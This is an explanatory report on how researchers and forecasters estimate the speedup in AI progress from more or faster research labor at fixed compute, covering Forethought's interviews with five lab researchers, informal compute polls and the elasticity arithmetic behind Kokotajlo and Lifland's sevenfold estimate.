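# Asking AI researchers how much more or faster researchers would speed up AI progress at fixed compute

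## What does it mean to ask about more or faster researchers with compute held fixed?

Companies that build large AI models improve them by training with more computing power (compute) and by finding better methods. Researchers look for better methods by proposing changes to a model's design, data or training and testing them in experiments on the company's chips. AI research therefore has two main inputs. Research labor is the work people or AI systems do to choose, code, run and interpret experiments. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test ideas, rather than for a product's final training run. Since at least 2024, forecasters have asked AI researchers how many times faster AI progress would go if research labor became far more plentiful or far faster while compute stayed the same.

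People ask this question because AI systems now do a growing part of the labor, and AI labor is easier to multiply than chips. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated the number of copies at probably hundreds of thousands for a model of that time, and at many millions within a few years. AI use inside the labs is already rising steeply. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch post for that model, the company's internal use of AI agents grew about 22-fold in six months, and the share of its research compute used for AI coding grew 100-fold. OpenAI adds that such figures do not by themselves measure research progress.

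Chips arrive more slowly. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5x a year and that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. A lab could then have a hundred times the labor but only a few times the chips. Progress would be much faster if labor can largely substitute for experiments, but otherwise most of the new labor would be waiting for chips to run experiments on.

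AI labor also runs on chips, and a chip running an AI programmer is not available for experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion paper to the AI 2027 scenario, keep this loss small by definition, since their imagined lab could run its whole AI coding workforce on 5% of its compute. "Fixed compute" in this literature usually means something similar, with the new workers taking little or no compute from experiments.

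### One turn of the research cycle

A researcher might suspect that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. She first reads, argues with colleagues, and decides whether a test is worth the compute. Then she writes code to assemble the new data, changes the training script, and uses tiny trial runs to find bugs. The experiment then runs for hours or weeks. Finally, she analyzes the result to work out whether the gain is real, whether it would hold in a larger model, and what to try next. If the result looks good, she repeats the process at a larger scale.

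Coming up with ideas, writing code and analyzing results take mostly people's time, while running an experiment takes mostly machine time. But runs need people too. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which sorts more than sixty research tasks into six categories, has a category for running things that includes watching a training run for trouble and keeping large clusters of chips healthy. AI has also taken over some parts of people's work more than others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026. According to Anthropic, the work of writing code and running experiments now "costs almost nothing in human time" but still uses compute, while people keep an advantage in research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from their results.

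A hypothetical example shows why very fast coding need not mean very fast research. Suppose the cycle takes ten days: two for the idea, four for code, three for the run and one for analysis. If coding becomes a hundred times faster, the cycle takes about six days, a speedup of 1.7x. If all the human work becomes a hundred times faster, the cycle takes just over three days, a speedup of 3.3x. No amount of extra labor will get it below three days while the run is unchanged.

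This arithmetic is too simple, and it both overstates and understates the speedup. It overstates the speedup because a lab's chips don't sit idle while one team writes code. In the typical month Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, many teams share the chips, which run one team's experiment while another team is coding or reading its results. If every team coded a hundred times faster, the lab would still have the same total machine time.

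It underestimates the speedup because extra labor can change what the machines run. With plenty of coders, a lab could check every experiment for bugs before launch, watch every run and stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and rework projects so that smaller runs are enough. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that even medium-sized experiments often run overnight with nobody watching. The lab could also concentrate its compute on fewer projects. They estimate that a team that normally gets 20% of a lab's compute might go only about 1.5 times faster with all of it, since it would still spend much of its time writing code, but could go about five times faster if coding were also near-instant. These are guesses, and small runs cannot always replace big ones. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a report on interviews with AI researchers, points out that some new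 algorithms work at large scale but fail at small scale.

### More people, faster people, better people

"Ten times the research labor" can mean ten times as many researchers, the same researchers working ten times as fast, or researchers whose judgment is so much better that they get ten times as much done. Surveys have used different versions, and an answer to one can't be used as an answer to another.

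Much of research happens in sequence, which limits how much adding people can help. If one experiment depends on the result of another, a larger team still cannot run both at once. People also duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call the resulting loss a parallel penalty. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, account for it by raising total research effort to a power no greater than 1. If that power were 0.5, a hundredfold increase in effort would count as only tenfold. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that even infinitely many of the best researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to run experiments and wait for them to finish.

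Faster researchers avoid much of this penalty. One person who works thirty times as fast can take the steps in order, learning from each, without having to coordinate with anyone. But the chips have not sped up, so a one-day run feels like a month to her. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe this as her having one thirtieth of the compute per unit of subjective time. Thirty times as many ordinary researchers would also have one thirtieth of the compute each, so the advantage of speed over numbers comes entirely from the thinking and coding between runs.

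Better researchers differ from more or faster ones because good taste lets them learn more from each hour of chip time. Someone who can tell in advance which nine of ten experiments will fail has, in effect, ten times the compute. It is unclear how many extra researchers that is worth. Ho and Whitfill say there is very little data on whether being twice as smart is as good as having twice as many researchers. They add that infinite copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would arguably have little impact on the world, which suggests that quantity cannot always make up for quality. This matters for forecasts because AI systems that code brilliantly but choose experiments only passably would add speed and numbers long before they added much taste.

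### Software progress and overall progress

The answers also depend on whether the question is about software progress or overall AI progress. Software progress is improvement in algorithms, data and methods that gets more capability from the same compute. Overall AI progress also includes growth in training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5x a year for leading language models since 2020. More researchers can speed up software progress, but at least at first they do little to speed up chip production.

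Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to training compute. On that split, if software progress went ten times faster and training compute kept growing at its usual rate, overall progress would go 5.5 times faster (half of ten plus half of one). Two researchers with identical beliefs could therefore answer 10x and 5.5x if one had software progress in mind and the other overall progress. The gap is smaller for small speedups, since doubling software progress makes overall progress 1.5 times faster. There is no gap if training compute is also frozen, because software is then the only thing still improving. In some versions of the question, "fixed" means that the stock of chips stops growing, and in others that it grows on trend both with and without the extra labor.

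The hypothetical also concerns a single step, so it leaves out the feedback loop in which better software makes the AI systems doing the research more capable, and they then improve the software further. The blog post *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* separates this feedback from the immediate effect of extra labor. The gain from extra labor in one period may be small whether or not accumulated discoveries make the same labor and chips more productive later. A survey answer of 3x therefore estimates only the initial speedup, and predicting whether progress then accelerates or fizzles out requires a further model.

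### Speedup, elasticity and substitution

A speedup is how many times faster progress goes than in the comparison case. At 5x, one year brings what would otherwise have taken five. To compare answers about different amounts of labor, forecasters turn speedups into an output elasticity, the percentage rise in the rate of progress from a 1% rise in one input when the others stay the same. For the large changes in survey questions, the calculation is

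output elasticity of labor = ln(speedup) / ln(labor multiple)

If ten times the researchers double the pace, the elasticity is ln 2 / ln 10, or about 0.30. An elasticity of 1 would mean that ten times the labor gives ten times the pace, and an elasticity of 0 would mean that extra labor does not change the pace. The formula uses logarithms because the effects compound. At a constant elasticity of 0.30, each tenfold increase in labor doubles the pace, so a hundredfold increase quadruples it.

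Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, estimated from the growth in Anthropic's code output that AI coding agents had made its researchers about 2.83 times as productive. He then applied a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which labor has an elasticity of 0.55 and compute has an elasticity of 0.45. At fixed compute, the overall research speedup is 2.83 to the power 0.55, or 1.77x. This is smaller than the productivity gain, which is why the question needs to mention compute. Under the same formula, doubling the pace of research would require researchers to be 3.5 times as productive as before.

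*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the elasticity is constant only if output is a power function of the input. Otherwise, the 0.30 above is an average over the range from today's staff to ten times as many, and the first extra researchers may add more than the last. If a hundred times the researchers gave only a 2.5x speedup, the same formula would yield 0.20. An elasticity from a survey therefore means little without the labor multiple used to calculate it.

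How quickly the elasticity falls as labor increases depends on the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. Kwa illustrates the extremes with left and right shoes, which are useless without each other, and butter and margarine, which are nearly interchangeable. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, labor and compute are more like the shoes. The scarce input increasingly limits output, and even unlimited labor can't raise output past a certain level.

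Whitfill and Wu give a reasonable argument for each side. More thought can replace some experiments, through better ideas, better selection and small pilot runs, but ideas eventually need a test that takes a lot of compute. To estimate which effect is stronger, they used 27 yearly observations of four labs (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024, looking at how the mix of chips and staff shifted as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When they counted raw research compute, they got an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that researchers and compute can readily replace each other. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models a lab could run, they got −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that neither can replace the other. The data are also weak, because for lack of anything better they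 assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute.

### Why forecasters ask people

The direct test would be to increase a lab's staff tenfold, hold its compute fixed and measure the change in its rate of progress. No lab has done this. The leading labs have added people and chips together, which is much of the reason it is so hard to separate the two effects in their records. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much innovation each budget allows. They concede that checking whether the results hold at the largest scale would take enough compute for a full training run of a leading model, which few organizations have.

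Cunningham and colleagues would ideally have labs randomize both labor and compute across teams, but that is expensive. Using AI labor in place of human labor would make the experiment cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. Comparing the last answer with the first two indicates how easily labor and compute substitute for each other. Suppose a manager thinks that doubling either input alone would make progress about 1.4 times as fast. If doubling both would make it about twice as fast, which is roughly 1.4 times 1.4, the elasticity of substitution is near 1, the borderline between complements and substitutes. A joint gain well above that product suggests that the inputs are complements, and a gain well below it suggests that they are substitutes.

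## What did lab researchers say about thirty copies of each colleague working thirty times faster?

In March 2024, five AI researchers who worked, or had worked, at leading AI companies considered a scenario in which thirty AI copies replaced each person at their company and each copy thought thirty times as fast as the original. Forethought published the interviews a year later. The scenario amounts to a 900-fold (30 × 30) increase in research labor. This is less far-fetched than it sounds, because one company's chips can run many copies of a model.

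Few people had asked researchers questions like these before. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) cites two recent interview studies, this one by Forethought and Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, which had eight participants. Epoch AI wanted to know what tasks make up AI research and when AI might take them over. Forethought's interviews are about a scenario in which AI has already taken over all of them.

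### The script

The interviewer first described the copies as having the same abilities as the people they replace. They can do whatever a person can do with a computer and the internet, such as writing code and papers or talking to colleagues. They are no smarter than the originals, so any improvement in research taste has to come from more time to think. The figure of 900 is only a rough measure of the total labor. It treats thirty people working side by side as equal to one person working thirty times as fast, which ignores the parallel penalty. But copies don't sleep, and one that works around the clock puts in about four times the hours of someone with a 40-hour week.

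"Fixed compute" here means that compute for experiments and training keeps growing at the rate of recent years, with or without the copies. That growth makes a large difference over long periods. Ten years of ordinary progress include ten years of growth in compute. A company that makes the same progress in two years gets only two years of that growth, so better software has to make up the rest. If software and training compute contribute equally to progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, software progress must be nine times faster for overall progress to be five times faster.

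Running the copies takes nothing away from this supply. Forethought's description of the scenario includes enough extra compute for them, but in the script this appears only among the replies to questions an interviewee might ask. Unless the emailed invitation had already covered the point, someone who didn't ask could have assumed that the copies would compete with experiments for chips, and would then probably have given a lower number.

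The interviewer first asked each researcher to pick a big past project of their own that had lasted at least a month, then estimate how long it would have taken with the copies and what would have stopped it from going even faster. For every bottleneck they named, the interviewer asked whether abundant labor could get around it. The interviewer then asked whether the copies could add much besides speed. One researcher expected well-tested, well-documented code, and a log of why the team had run each experiment and what it had learned.

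The interviewer then asked about "the overall pace of frontier lab AI capabilities progress". The researchers were to estimate how long it would take, with the copies, to make the progress that would ordinarily come in the next 3, 10 and 30 years. The copies worked at the interviewee's own company, and the question doesn't specify whether rival labs have them too. It is also unclear what counts as ordinary progress, because Forethought describes it as progress at the recent pace, while the script refers to whatever would happen in the coming years without the copies. Under the script's wording, a researcher who expected progress to slow down anyway would have less progress to match, and so might give a higher speedup for the longer periods.

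When researchers named compute as a bottleneck, the interviewer listed ways around it, leaving out any they had already mentioned: avoiding bugs in experiments, designing experiments better, making them smaller wherever possible, and allocating chips and people better. Under the script, the interviewer could give this list during the question about overall pace, so some researchers may have heard it before settling on a number and others afterward. The interviewer also asked which tasks could bring massive gains without running into a bottleneck, and ended by inviting further thoughts.

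### The answers

Dividing the ordinary time by the time with the copies turns each answer into a speedup.

| Researcher | One past project | 3 years of progress | 10 years of progress | Another period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x | 2x to 2.5x | 3x (30 years) |
| 2 | 2x to 10x | no answer | no answer | 3.3x (5 years) |
| 3 | 8x to 11x, possibly far more | no answer | no answer | 20x (60 years) |
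| 4 | 10x | 10x | 2.5x to 3.3x | no answer |
| 5 | no answer | 3x | 5x to 10x | no answer |

Forethought summarizes the overall pace as 2 to 20 times faster. The lowest answer is below that range, since Researcher 1 thought three years of progress would take two, a speedup of 1.5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who later built a forecast on the interviews, put the low end at about 1.5x. The 20x comes from Researcher 3 alone, who thought 60 years of progress would take three. The script doesn't mention 60 years, so this researcher may have turned the question around and estimated how much progress three years would bring.

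No period has an answer from all five researchers. Researchers 1, 4 and 5 gave speedups of 1.5x to 10x for three years of progress and 2x to 10x for ten years. The range of 2 to 20 therefore mixes answers about 3, 5, 10, 30 and 60 years of progress, which may explain some of its width.

Researcher 4's estimates imply that the speedup would shrink over time, while Researcher 5's imply that it would grow. Researcher 4 expected three years of progress in 0.3 years, but ten years of progress in three or four. The last seven years' worth would therefore take 2.7 to 3.7 years, a speedup of only 1.9x to 2.6x. Researcher 5 expected the first three years' worth to take a year and all ten to take one or two. If all ten take two years, the speedup for the last seven is 7x. If they take one, the last seven take no time, which shows how rough these numbers are. Researcher 1 also expected acceleration,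 from 1.5x at first to between 3.3x and 4x for the last twenty of the thirty years.

Two of the recorded reasons would explain these patterns, although Forethought does not identify who gave them. One researcher expected the copies to use up the easy advances, after which better algorithms would bring diminishing returns unless compute grew to match. Progress would then start fast and slow down. Another expected a paradigm shift within three to ten years, comparable to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Abundant labor would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to that shift, so the largest gains might come later.

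Which of the two looks more optimistic therefore depends on the period. The three-year answers are probably closer to the immediate effect of extra labor, because the ten-year answers also depend on guesses about how soon good ideas run out and what replaces them.

The fastest answers leave very little time for training. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that training runs can now take three months or more. Researcher 4's first three years of progress would take less than four months, enough for about one such run. At Researcher 3's 20x, five years of ordinary progress would have to happen during a single three-month run. Chan and colleagues mention that a lab could avoid some of the waiting by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained, or by making training more efficient, but they consider it unclear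 how far either approach can go.

The answers don't consistently show a single project speeding up more than the whole field, as one might expect given that one team can get chips ahead of others but all teams together cannot. Researcher 4 gave 10x both for a past project and for 3 years of progress, but only about a third or a quarter of that for 10 years. Researcher 1 thought the project would go 50% faster, less than the speedups they gave for 10 and 30 years of progress. (If "50% faster" meant half the time, the project speedup would be 2x.) Researcher 2's 3.3x is within the range of 2x to 10x they gave for a project.

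Researcher 3's project had taken eight months. The researcher conservatively estimated that it would take three or four weeks with the copies, but saw some chance of it taking two to seven days, a speedup of roughly 35x to 120x. The overall figure of 20x is between these two estimates.

The answers about projects leave out an important benefit of more labor, the chance to choose a better project. They also depend on the project. One that was mostly coding would speed up far more than one that was mostly waiting for runs, so two people could answer 1.5x and 10x without disagreeing about how AI research works.

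### Getting more out of the same chips

The researchers' answers about the items on the interviewer's list differ even more than their estimates of overall pace. The table below converts percentages to multipliers. Most of the numbers are estimates of how much faster the experimental part of a project would go, but for better allocation, Researchers 1, 3 and 5 estimated the effect on the entire project.

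| Researcher | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments | Better allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.05x | 1.2x |
| 2 | 1.5x to 2x | less than no bugs | more than no bugs | about the same as no bugs |
| 3 | 2x to 5x | 2x to 4x | 10x | 10x to 100x |
| 4 | 2x to 5x | 2x to 5x | a massive gain | little effect |
| 5 | 1.05x | 1.1x to 1.15x | 1.15x to 1.2x | 1.05x |

Researchers 1 and 5 expected no single item to add more than 30% to the speed, while Researchers 3 and 4 expected several to at least double it. People who were optimistic about one item were not always optimistic about another. Researcher 4 expected a massive gain from smaller experiments but thought that allocation hardly mattered. Researcher 3 thought allocation could be worth up to 100x, but was very uncertain.

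Researcher 5 gave the lowest estimate, or tied for it, in three of the four columns, yet gave the highest speedup for ten years of progress. Most of that speedup must come from something outside the interviewer's list. Researcher 2 named other gains and valued each at 2x: mixed-precision training (doing much of the arithmetic with shorter, less exact numbers) and tweaks to model architecture, data curation and optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model during training). The items on the interviewer's list also overlap, since a better-designed experiment is often a smaller one. Multiplying the estimates together typically gives a much larger speedup than the same people gave directly.

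Researchers may disagree about bugs partly because they define the word differently. One researcher pointed out that a broad definition includes an experiment with flawless code that turns out to answer a misguided question. Never running such experiments would help significantly. Ordinary coding errors do less harm, especially in large experiments, because teams usually find them in smaller trial runs first. These errors are more common in some areas, such as reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward. Removing them would not shorten the time it takes to write the first version of the code, run the experiment or analyze the result.

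One researcher's gut reaction was that near-optimal experiment design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Another argued that many people are already good at choosing experiments, that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get, and that past experiments are a limited guide to new directions.

Others saw more room for improvement. Automated researchers could read the entire research literature, which no person can do, and quickly share ideas across the field. One researcher thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, in which a few are worth far more than the rest, and that the copies might pick more of those few. If value is distributed that way, choosing better experiments could multiply progress without additional chips. It is less clear that the copies would choose better, because they have only the judgment of the people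 they replace and would have to improve on those people's choices by thinking longer and reading more.

### Why some expected little and others a lot

Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said there is already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so abundant labor would not bring enormous speedups. Another listed many things the copies could improve, from training data to model architecture, but added that testing the changes would still take compute.

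Fixed compute limits small experiments less, because writing the code often takes longer than running it. In Epoch AI's interviews, coding and debugging took up more of a project than forming hypotheses and planning. If coding became nearly instant, a lab could test many more ideas at small scale.

How much the copies would help depends on whether small experiments predict what happens in large models. One researcher gave the example of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. These may fail when small and work when large. Another example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a lab that tested it only on the small models could have discarded one of the most useful methods in the field.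 The researcher thought choosing the scale carefully would partly solve the problem. Another interviewee expected AI to have better information, and perhaps better-calibrated intuitions, about which ideas deserve a large test.

Research since then has not settled the question. The same uncertainty led Whitfill and Wu to two very different estimates of how well labor can replace compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats innovations that depend on scale as a possible compute bottleneck but calls the evidence shaky. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that more research could plausibly improve these extrapolations.

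Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) offers a historical argument for optimism. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so fewer and fewer experiments near the largest scale were possible. If progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed, but it didn't. This is decent evidence that labs can manage with few large tests. But during those years, each new model was also a test at a larger scale. In the interview scenario, ideas would arrive many times faster while the largest possible run grew no faster than usual, and the past ten years don't show how well small experiments would work under those conditions.

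Coordination was another reason for caution. One researcher doubted that more workers would mean proportionally more projects. The work might be hard to divide, and the copies might spend their time reviewing each other's code, just as adding engineers to a project can slow it down. This objection applies much more to the thirty copies than to the thirtyfold speed.

One researcher took nearly the opposite view of large organizations. Human companies waste effort because parts of the organization pursue their own aims and because information must pass through a few busy executives. A company of AIs could assign many more workers to supervision, or use identical copies of one model as workers, which might be easier to coordinate. The researcher expected large gains from this but also suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments, which companies run despite their internal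 problems. If so, the case is considerably weaker, because fixing the organization would mostly improve less important work. Another view was that labs already use their chips very efficiently, particularly in large experiments, so better allocation would add little.

Some work needs little compute. One researcher pointed to prompting and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in steps. Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a narrower task, also uses a small fraction of a lab's compute, and the researcher thought a shortage of talent limited it more than a shortage of chips. With the copies, a company could produce many more specialized models. Such gains may run out sooner than gains from better training methods, but they could make progress very fast in the first months of the scenario.

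The most unusual proposal was to have most of the copies write training data. They would work together on scientific problems in a kind of bureaucracy, organized so that the group was more capable than any member. The company would then train its next model to imitate the group's work, and use that model to form a still more capable group. The extra labor would go directly into the model instead of into ideas that have to wait to be tested, although training each new model would still take compute.

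One researcher pointed out that progress is limited by real-world data as well as by chips. Robotics needs data from physical robots, and AI for protein folding or for controlling fusion reactors needs physical measurements to confirm that it works. To someone thinking thirty times faster, those measurements would seem to take thirty times as long. The researcher would use the extra labor to build laboratories that give faster feedback.

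### Who answered, and what the scenario left out

The interviewers found all five researchers through their own professional networks, and consider the answers most representative of researchers who expect relatively quick progress over the next decade. With so few people, one answer can change the range a lot. Without Researcher 3, the highest estimate of overall pace would be 10x. The answers also may not be fully independent. At least one interviewee learned that most of the others had named compute as a bottleneck, and was glad, because an explosion driven by software alone "just sounds terrifying". Forethought does not record whether this happened before or after that person gave estimates.

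The authors also list several ways in which the scenario is unrealistic. Some interviewees thought that a company with so much labor would raise its compute above trend by having the copies design better chips or earn money to buy more chips, and one researcher imagined it buying chip companies outright. Any such gain would add to the speedups in the table. Other simplifications make progress in the scenario too fast. A company may want its AIs to do things other than research, and it would still need people to maintain buildings and machines and to meet with outsiders. The scenario also leaves out regulation, and several interviewees remarked that the rest of the world would change too.

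One researcher thought AI workers were highly unlikely to differ from people only in speed, and expected them to be much better at some things and worse at others. This has been right so far. According to Chan and colleagues, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

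The low answers from 2024 now look too low. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes an investigation in which METR found that capabilities progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and attributed most of the continued acceleration to AI. Anthropic staff informally estimated the boost to their own work at about 12x. If a boost of that size is enough to double the pace of progress, it is hard to defend the estimate that 900 times the labor would increase it only 1.5x.

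## What can questions about ten times more or less compute tell us about faster researchers?

Many researchers have worked with more or less compute than they were used to, for example after changing jobs, but no one has worked at a company with thirty copies of each employee. Questions about compute are therefore easier to answer from experience than Forethought's scenario. The answers also help estimate the effect of faster researchers, because people who work faster have less compute for each hour of their own work. In their April 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland started from two informal polls about compute and estimated that software progress would go about seven times as fast if researchers worked thirty times as fast.

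### The polls

Respondents estimated how much faster their overall research progress would be with ten times the compute they had, or how much slower with a tenth of it. On Twitter, 185 people answered the question about more compute. Their median speedup was between 1.2x and 2x, toward the high end. (The result is probably a range because Twitter polls allow at most four options.) On Slack, six AI safety researchers answered both questions. With ten times the compute, their median estimate was a 1.18x speedup, with answers from 1.01x to more than 1.5x. With a tenth of the compute, their median estimate was 0.6x their current pace, with answers from 0.2x to 1x.

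The polls' only evidence about having less compute therefore comes from six people. At least one of them expected to lose nothing from a 90% cut. That is believable for someone who mostly reads, writes and runs small tests, but would be strange from someone who trains large models. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the polls informal and nonscientific but "better than nothing".

### Why a question about compute can answer one about labor

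Imagine a film of an AI lab, played at thirty times normal speed. Everything happens thirty times as fast, including research progress, but so does the computing. Now slow the chips back down to their real speed and leave the people fast. To those people, the lab looks like today's except that its chips run at a thirtieth of their usual speed. In each hour of their own time, they make as much progress as today's researchers would make in an hour with chips that slow. They also fit thirty such hours into every hour on the clock. So if researchers work *s* times as fast,

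speedup = *s* × (pace with 1/*s* of the compute)

where today's pace is 1. If the pace follows a power law with an output elasticity of compute *β*, then cutting compute to 1/*s* reduces the pace to *s*^(−*β*), and the speedup is *s*^(1−*β*). The output elasticity of speed is therefore 1 minus that of compute. If 1% more compute makes progress 0.4% faster, then 1% faster researchers make it 0.6% faster. The more research depends on compute, the less there is to gain from speed.

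This works only for faster researchers, not for more of them. Doubling the number of researchers and chips is like opening a second lab next to the first, and the two labs might spend much of their time discovering the same things. The elasticities of headcount and compute therefore don't have to add up to 1, and we can't tell from the polls how much thirty times as many researchers would help.

A careful answer to the question about less compute would include some of the gains that Forethought's interviewer had to ask about separately. A researcher with a tenth of the compute has ten times as long to plan how to use each unit, so she can look harder for bugs and find ways to shrink her experiments. Someone who clicks on an answer in a few seconds probably hasn't thought of this, and may overestimate the slowdown.

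### From 0.6x to a sevenfold speedup

Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the Slack median from 0.6x to 0.4x to represent researchers at leading AI companies, then estimated that with a thirtieth of the compute, progress would run at about 22% of its current pace. Thirty times 22% is 6.6, which they rounded to 7.

A strict power law through the 0.4x figure for a tenth of the compute would give 26% at a thirtieth, and a speedup of 7.8x. The forecasters say only that they extrapolated "a bit", but their lower figure makes sense if compute matters more as it gets scarcer. With their figure, the elasticity is 0.40 for the cut to a tenth and 0.54 for the further cut to a thirtieth. Using the power law instead would change the speedup only a little.

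Adjusting 0.6x to 0.4x makes a large difference. The table applies the power law to the adjusted figure and to the Slack median and extremes.

| Pace with a tenth of the compute | Elasticity of compute | Elasticity of speed | Speedup if researchers work 30 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x (highest Slack answer) | 0 | 1 | 30x |
| 0.6x (Slack median) | 0.22 | 0.78 | 14x |
| 0.4x (after the adjustment) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 7.8x |
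| 0.2x (lowest Slack answer) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.8x |

The adjustment nearly halves the speedup, so the forecasters' judgment matters about as much as the poll. They reasoned, sensibly, that the Slack respondents seemed to do less compute-intensive work than the Twitter respondents, who may in turn do less than researchers at the leading companies. The answers about extra compute fit this, since the Slack median was below the whole Twitter range.

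It is much harder to say how large the adjustment should be. If the Twitter median was 1.8x, the elasticity would be 0.26, compared with 0.07 for the Slack group's answer to the same question. If the Twitter respondents' elasticity for a cut was higher than the Slack group's by the same amount, it would be about 0.40, and their pace with a tenth of the compute would be almost exactly the forecasters' 0.4x. But it could just as well be higher by the same ratio, about 3.5 times. Their pace would then be 0.16x, and researchers working thirty times as fast would speed up progress only about 2x. Neither calculation adjusts further for people at the leading companies. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't describe such a calculation, and present 0.4x as speculation.

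The 7x figure is for software progress. With software and training compute contributing equally, it corresponds to about 4x for overall progress. That is within the range of answers in Forethought's interviews, although those researchers were also imagining thirty times as many workers. The forecast then multiplies the 7x by guesses about the effects of having more researchers and more capable ones.

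### Why extra compute helps less than lost compute hurts

The Slack group's median answer was that they would speed up to 1.18x with ten times as much compute. If a single power law described their answers, their slowdown to 0.6x with a tenth of the compute would imply a speedup to about 1.7x. The implied elasticity of compute is 0.07 for an increase and 0.22 for a cut.

This asymmetry may be real, since we would expect it if labor and compute are poor substitutes. A researcher with ten times the chips soon runs out of time to think of good uses for them, while one with a tenth of the chips spends more time waiting.

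Some of the difference could also come from how quickly people imagine adapting. A sudden cut would interrupt running experiments, while extra chips might sit idle until someone planned new projects. The questions didn't specify how long respondents would have had to adjust. If the six researchers were thinking of the first few weeks after a cut, 0.6x is too low for a lab that has had time to reorganize, and the speedup from faster researchers would be larger than the table shows.

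The asymmetry also makes the larger poll, the one on Twitter, less useful. Faster researchers have less compute per hour of their own time, so the relevant answers are those about a cut in compute, which the Twitter respondents did not give. Their answers are evidence about slower researchers. By the same formula, if everyone worked at a tenth of their normal speed, progress would go at a tenth of the pace that people reach with ten times the compute. If that much compute gives a 2x speedup, progress would go at a fifth of today's pace. Using the Slack group's 1.18x to predict the effect of faster researchers would give a speedup of about 23x, well above the 14x from their answer about a cut.

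### Fewer chips or slower chips

A person asked to imagine having "10% as much compute" will probably picture losing nine out of ten chips. The film argument instead requires that the lab keep all its chips but run each one at a tenth of its speed. Total compute is the same in both cases, but with slower chips every experiment also takes ten times as long.

A researcher might think for five hours, run an experiment on one chip for another five, and need the result before she can plan the next experiment. She has thirty chips but rarely needs more than one, so losing the other twenty-nine would barely slow her down, and she would truthfully answer about 1x. The formula would then give a 30x speedup if she worked thirty times as fast. But her thinking would take ten minutes and the experiment would still take five hours, so the speedup would be only 1.9x.

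A question about slower chips would have led to the right answer. With chips thirty times slower, her experiment would take 150 hours, and the whole cycle would take 155 hours instead of ten. Her pace would be about 0.065x, and thirty times that is 1.9x.

The example is extreme because she has nothing else to do while she waits. In a real lab, people work on several projects at once. They can also do their experiments one after another instead of side by side, spreading each run over more chips to shorten it. Where that works well, slower chips are hardly worse than fewer chips. But each step of a training run depends on the one before, and spreading a small run over hundreds of chips soon stops making it faster.

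For most research, then, slower chips are at least as bad as fewer chips, because one fast chip can do the work of ten slow ones in turn, but ten slow chips can't always finish a single job as quickly. If the Slack respondents pictured fewer chips, their answers probably overstate the speedup from faster researchers. The error could be large, since most of Forethought's interviewees said the main constraint was how long experiments take.

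The largest models are an exception. A model has to fit in the combined memory of the chips that train it, so a lab with a tenth of its chips might be unable to train its largest models, while a lab with slower chips could still train them eventually. Someone who works on such models might reasonably answer that losing nine tenths of the chips would cut their pace to less than 0.1x. That answer would make no sense for chips that ran ten times slower, because the lab could at worst do everything ten times more slowly. The lowest Slack answer was 0.2x, which is above 0.1x.

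A better question for this calculation would be how much slower your research would go if every experiment took ten times as long but you could still run just as many at once. Anyone who has waited for a long training run could make a reasonable guess.

### Whose compute, and for what

The respondents estimated their own progress, while the forecast is about a whole company. A researcher who loses most of her compute can still learn from her colleagues' large experiments, and can switch to questions that need fewer chips. If the whole company loses most of its compute, there are fewer large experiments to learn from. Individual answers therefore probably understate how much a company depends on compute, which is another reason to suspect that the 14x from the raw Slack median is too high.

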